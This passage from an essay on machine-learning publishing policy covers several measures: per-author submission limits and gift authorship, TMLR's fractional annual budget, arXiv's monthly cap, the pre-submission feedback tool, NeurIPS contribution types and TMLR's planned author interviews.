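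The rule also gives newcomers with several papers an incentive to get around the one-paper limit by adding an experienced researcher who did none of the work, a practice called gift authorship. The chairs acknowledge this, say they are watching for it and ask people to report offers. The 20-paper limit is partly meant to prevent the sale of authorship on a large scale, but an experienced researcher with two papers could still be added to 18 others.

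Randomly rejecting papers from authors who exceed a submission limit can remove more papers than necessary. Suppose the limit is 20 and two researchers each have 21 submissions, one of them joint. Rejecting the joint paper brings both within the limit, but picking one at random from each list will usually remove two. *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025) proposes choosing which papers to reject so as to keep as many as possible. On 11 years of ICLR data, its method avoided up to 19% of desk rejections.

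### An annual budget at TMLR

In the summer of 2026, TMLR introduced a different kind of limit, an annual budget for each author. Every submission uses part of the budget of each of its authors. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* set the budget so that someone who writes alone can submit two papers a year, while someone whose papers all have nine authors can submit nine. A solo paper therefore uses half the budget and a nine-author paper one ninth, so an author could submit one solo paper and up to four nine-author papers in the same year.

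The rule comes from Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, which asks how to be fair to people who work in teams. Most limits, including ICLR's, count a joint paper in full against every author, although the team shares responsibility for the reviewing it causes. Charging each author less solves that problem but creates a reason to add names. In the basic version of the rule, a paper with k authors costs each of them

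1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k)

A solo paper uses 1 unit of its author's budget, and a two-author paper uses two thirds of a unit from each author, or four thirds in total. Two people with a budget of 2 each can therefore submit four solo papers between them, but only three if they put both names on every paper. Trading authorship this way leaves them worse off than listing authors honestly, though someone could still gain by adding a friend who never submits.

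TMLR uses an adjusted version that also reduces the number of papers a group can submit when its members share authorship. Nine people working alone could submit 18 papers, but only nine if they all signed every paper. Desk-rejected papers count toward the limit, so an author who submits an unfinished one loses part of that year's allowance. Active reviewers and editors get double the allowance, which rewards reviewing without requiring the journal to judge the quality of each review.

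A limit of two solo papers a year is a real restriction, unlike a limit of 20 papers at one conference. But rejected authors can submit elsewhere, and a journal earns no fees from papers that go to its rivals.

### First results of the limits

If the early, unofficial total for ICLR 2027 is roughly right, the conference received far more papers than the year before despite its new rules. Submissions can still rise under a per-author limit if more people submit. The conference has not yet announced its decisions, so it is too early to tell whether reviewing has improved.

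Gooding (2026) reported in October that the preprint server arXiv had also limited authors to two submissions a month because AI-generated papers were overwhelming its moderators and delaying good papers. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) found that arXiv received a record 42,152 papers that month. One month is too short to judge the rule, and the total might have been higher without it. The limit also allows 24 papers a year, more than most people would write even with an AI agent's help.

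### Feedback before submission

Limits reduce the number of papers one person can submit, but they don't make any paper more rigorous. Some conferences have tried to help authors find their mistakes before review. Google's Paper Assistant Tool uses Gemini models to look for gaps in proofs, weak experiments and unclear writing. ICLR offered authors one free check each during a week in September 2026, and reviewers never see the feedback.

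ICLR (2026) lists what authors at earlier conferences reported about the tool. In a pilot at STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, 94% found the feedback helpful and 85% said it had made their paper clearer. At ICML, 35.4% of authors with theoretical results said the tool had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix. Of authors with experimental results, 31% said it had prompted them to run new experiments.

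The ICML answers are more informative because they describe something authors did. If the bird student had tuned the baseline on a tool's advice, the student could have found out before writing the abstract that the new layer was no better. But only authors who chose to use the tool could answer, and those it had helped may have been more likely to reply. The surveys also don't show whether the new experiments led anyone to weaken a claim. ICLR's organisers say the tool identifies problems that reviewers might raise, so authors could also learn from it how to make a weak paper look complete. Organisers could test the tool's effect by offering it to a random half of the authors who want it and comparing the errors in the two groups' papers.

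### Room for negative results

In 2026, NeurIPS tried to change what reviewers reward by asking authors in its main programme to choose one of five contribution types and telling reviewers to apply the usual criteria differently to each. Most papers would be "General". The other types were "Theory", "Use-Inspired", "Concept & Feasibility" and "Negative Results".

Authors who find that a promising idea fails now have a category for reporting it, so they have less reason to hunt for one benchmark on which it works. But NeurIPS sets a high bar for originality and significance in this category. One of its examples is a famous 2016 paper showing that the usual explanations of why models do well on new data could not account for deep neural networks. A student who tuned the baseline properly and found that a new layer added nothing would have a useful negative result, but probably not one original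 or significant enough to qualify. The high bar makes some sense, because Tiokhin and colleagues' model suggested that easy rewards for negative results would encourage small, uninformative studies.

"Concept & Feasibility" is for highly original ideas that are too broad to validate in one paper. It lets authors admit that their experiments cover only part of what they propose, so they should have less need to overstate. It could also attract authors who would rather make large claims than test them, and reviewers will have to tell the two kinds of submission apart.

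### Interviews and ambition at TMLR

Starting in January 2027, TMLR will ask some authors to take an automated interview about their paper before it goes to reviewers, according to the journal's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026). Each author will also have to explain in a sentence or two how the paper fits into their longer-term research. An interview may be a better test than a detector because it checks whether the authors understand the work rather than who typed it, though it cannot show that the work is right.

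The editors also plan to ask for much more ambitious papers. They argue that AI can now do much of the routine work, so research that a few generic prompts could produce should count as no more than a class project. Some of their suggestions would clearly add rigour, such as registering a study's plan in advance, testing a benchmark against how people actually use it, or trying a new optimiser in a large training run.

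This is a considerable change for TMLR. Under its published criteria, editors should accept a paper if the evidence supports its claims and some readers would be interested, even if the contribution is modest. An author with a small, well-supported result therefore had no need to exaggerate it. If editors start rejecting such papers for lack of ambition, authors will again have a reason to exaggerate their results.
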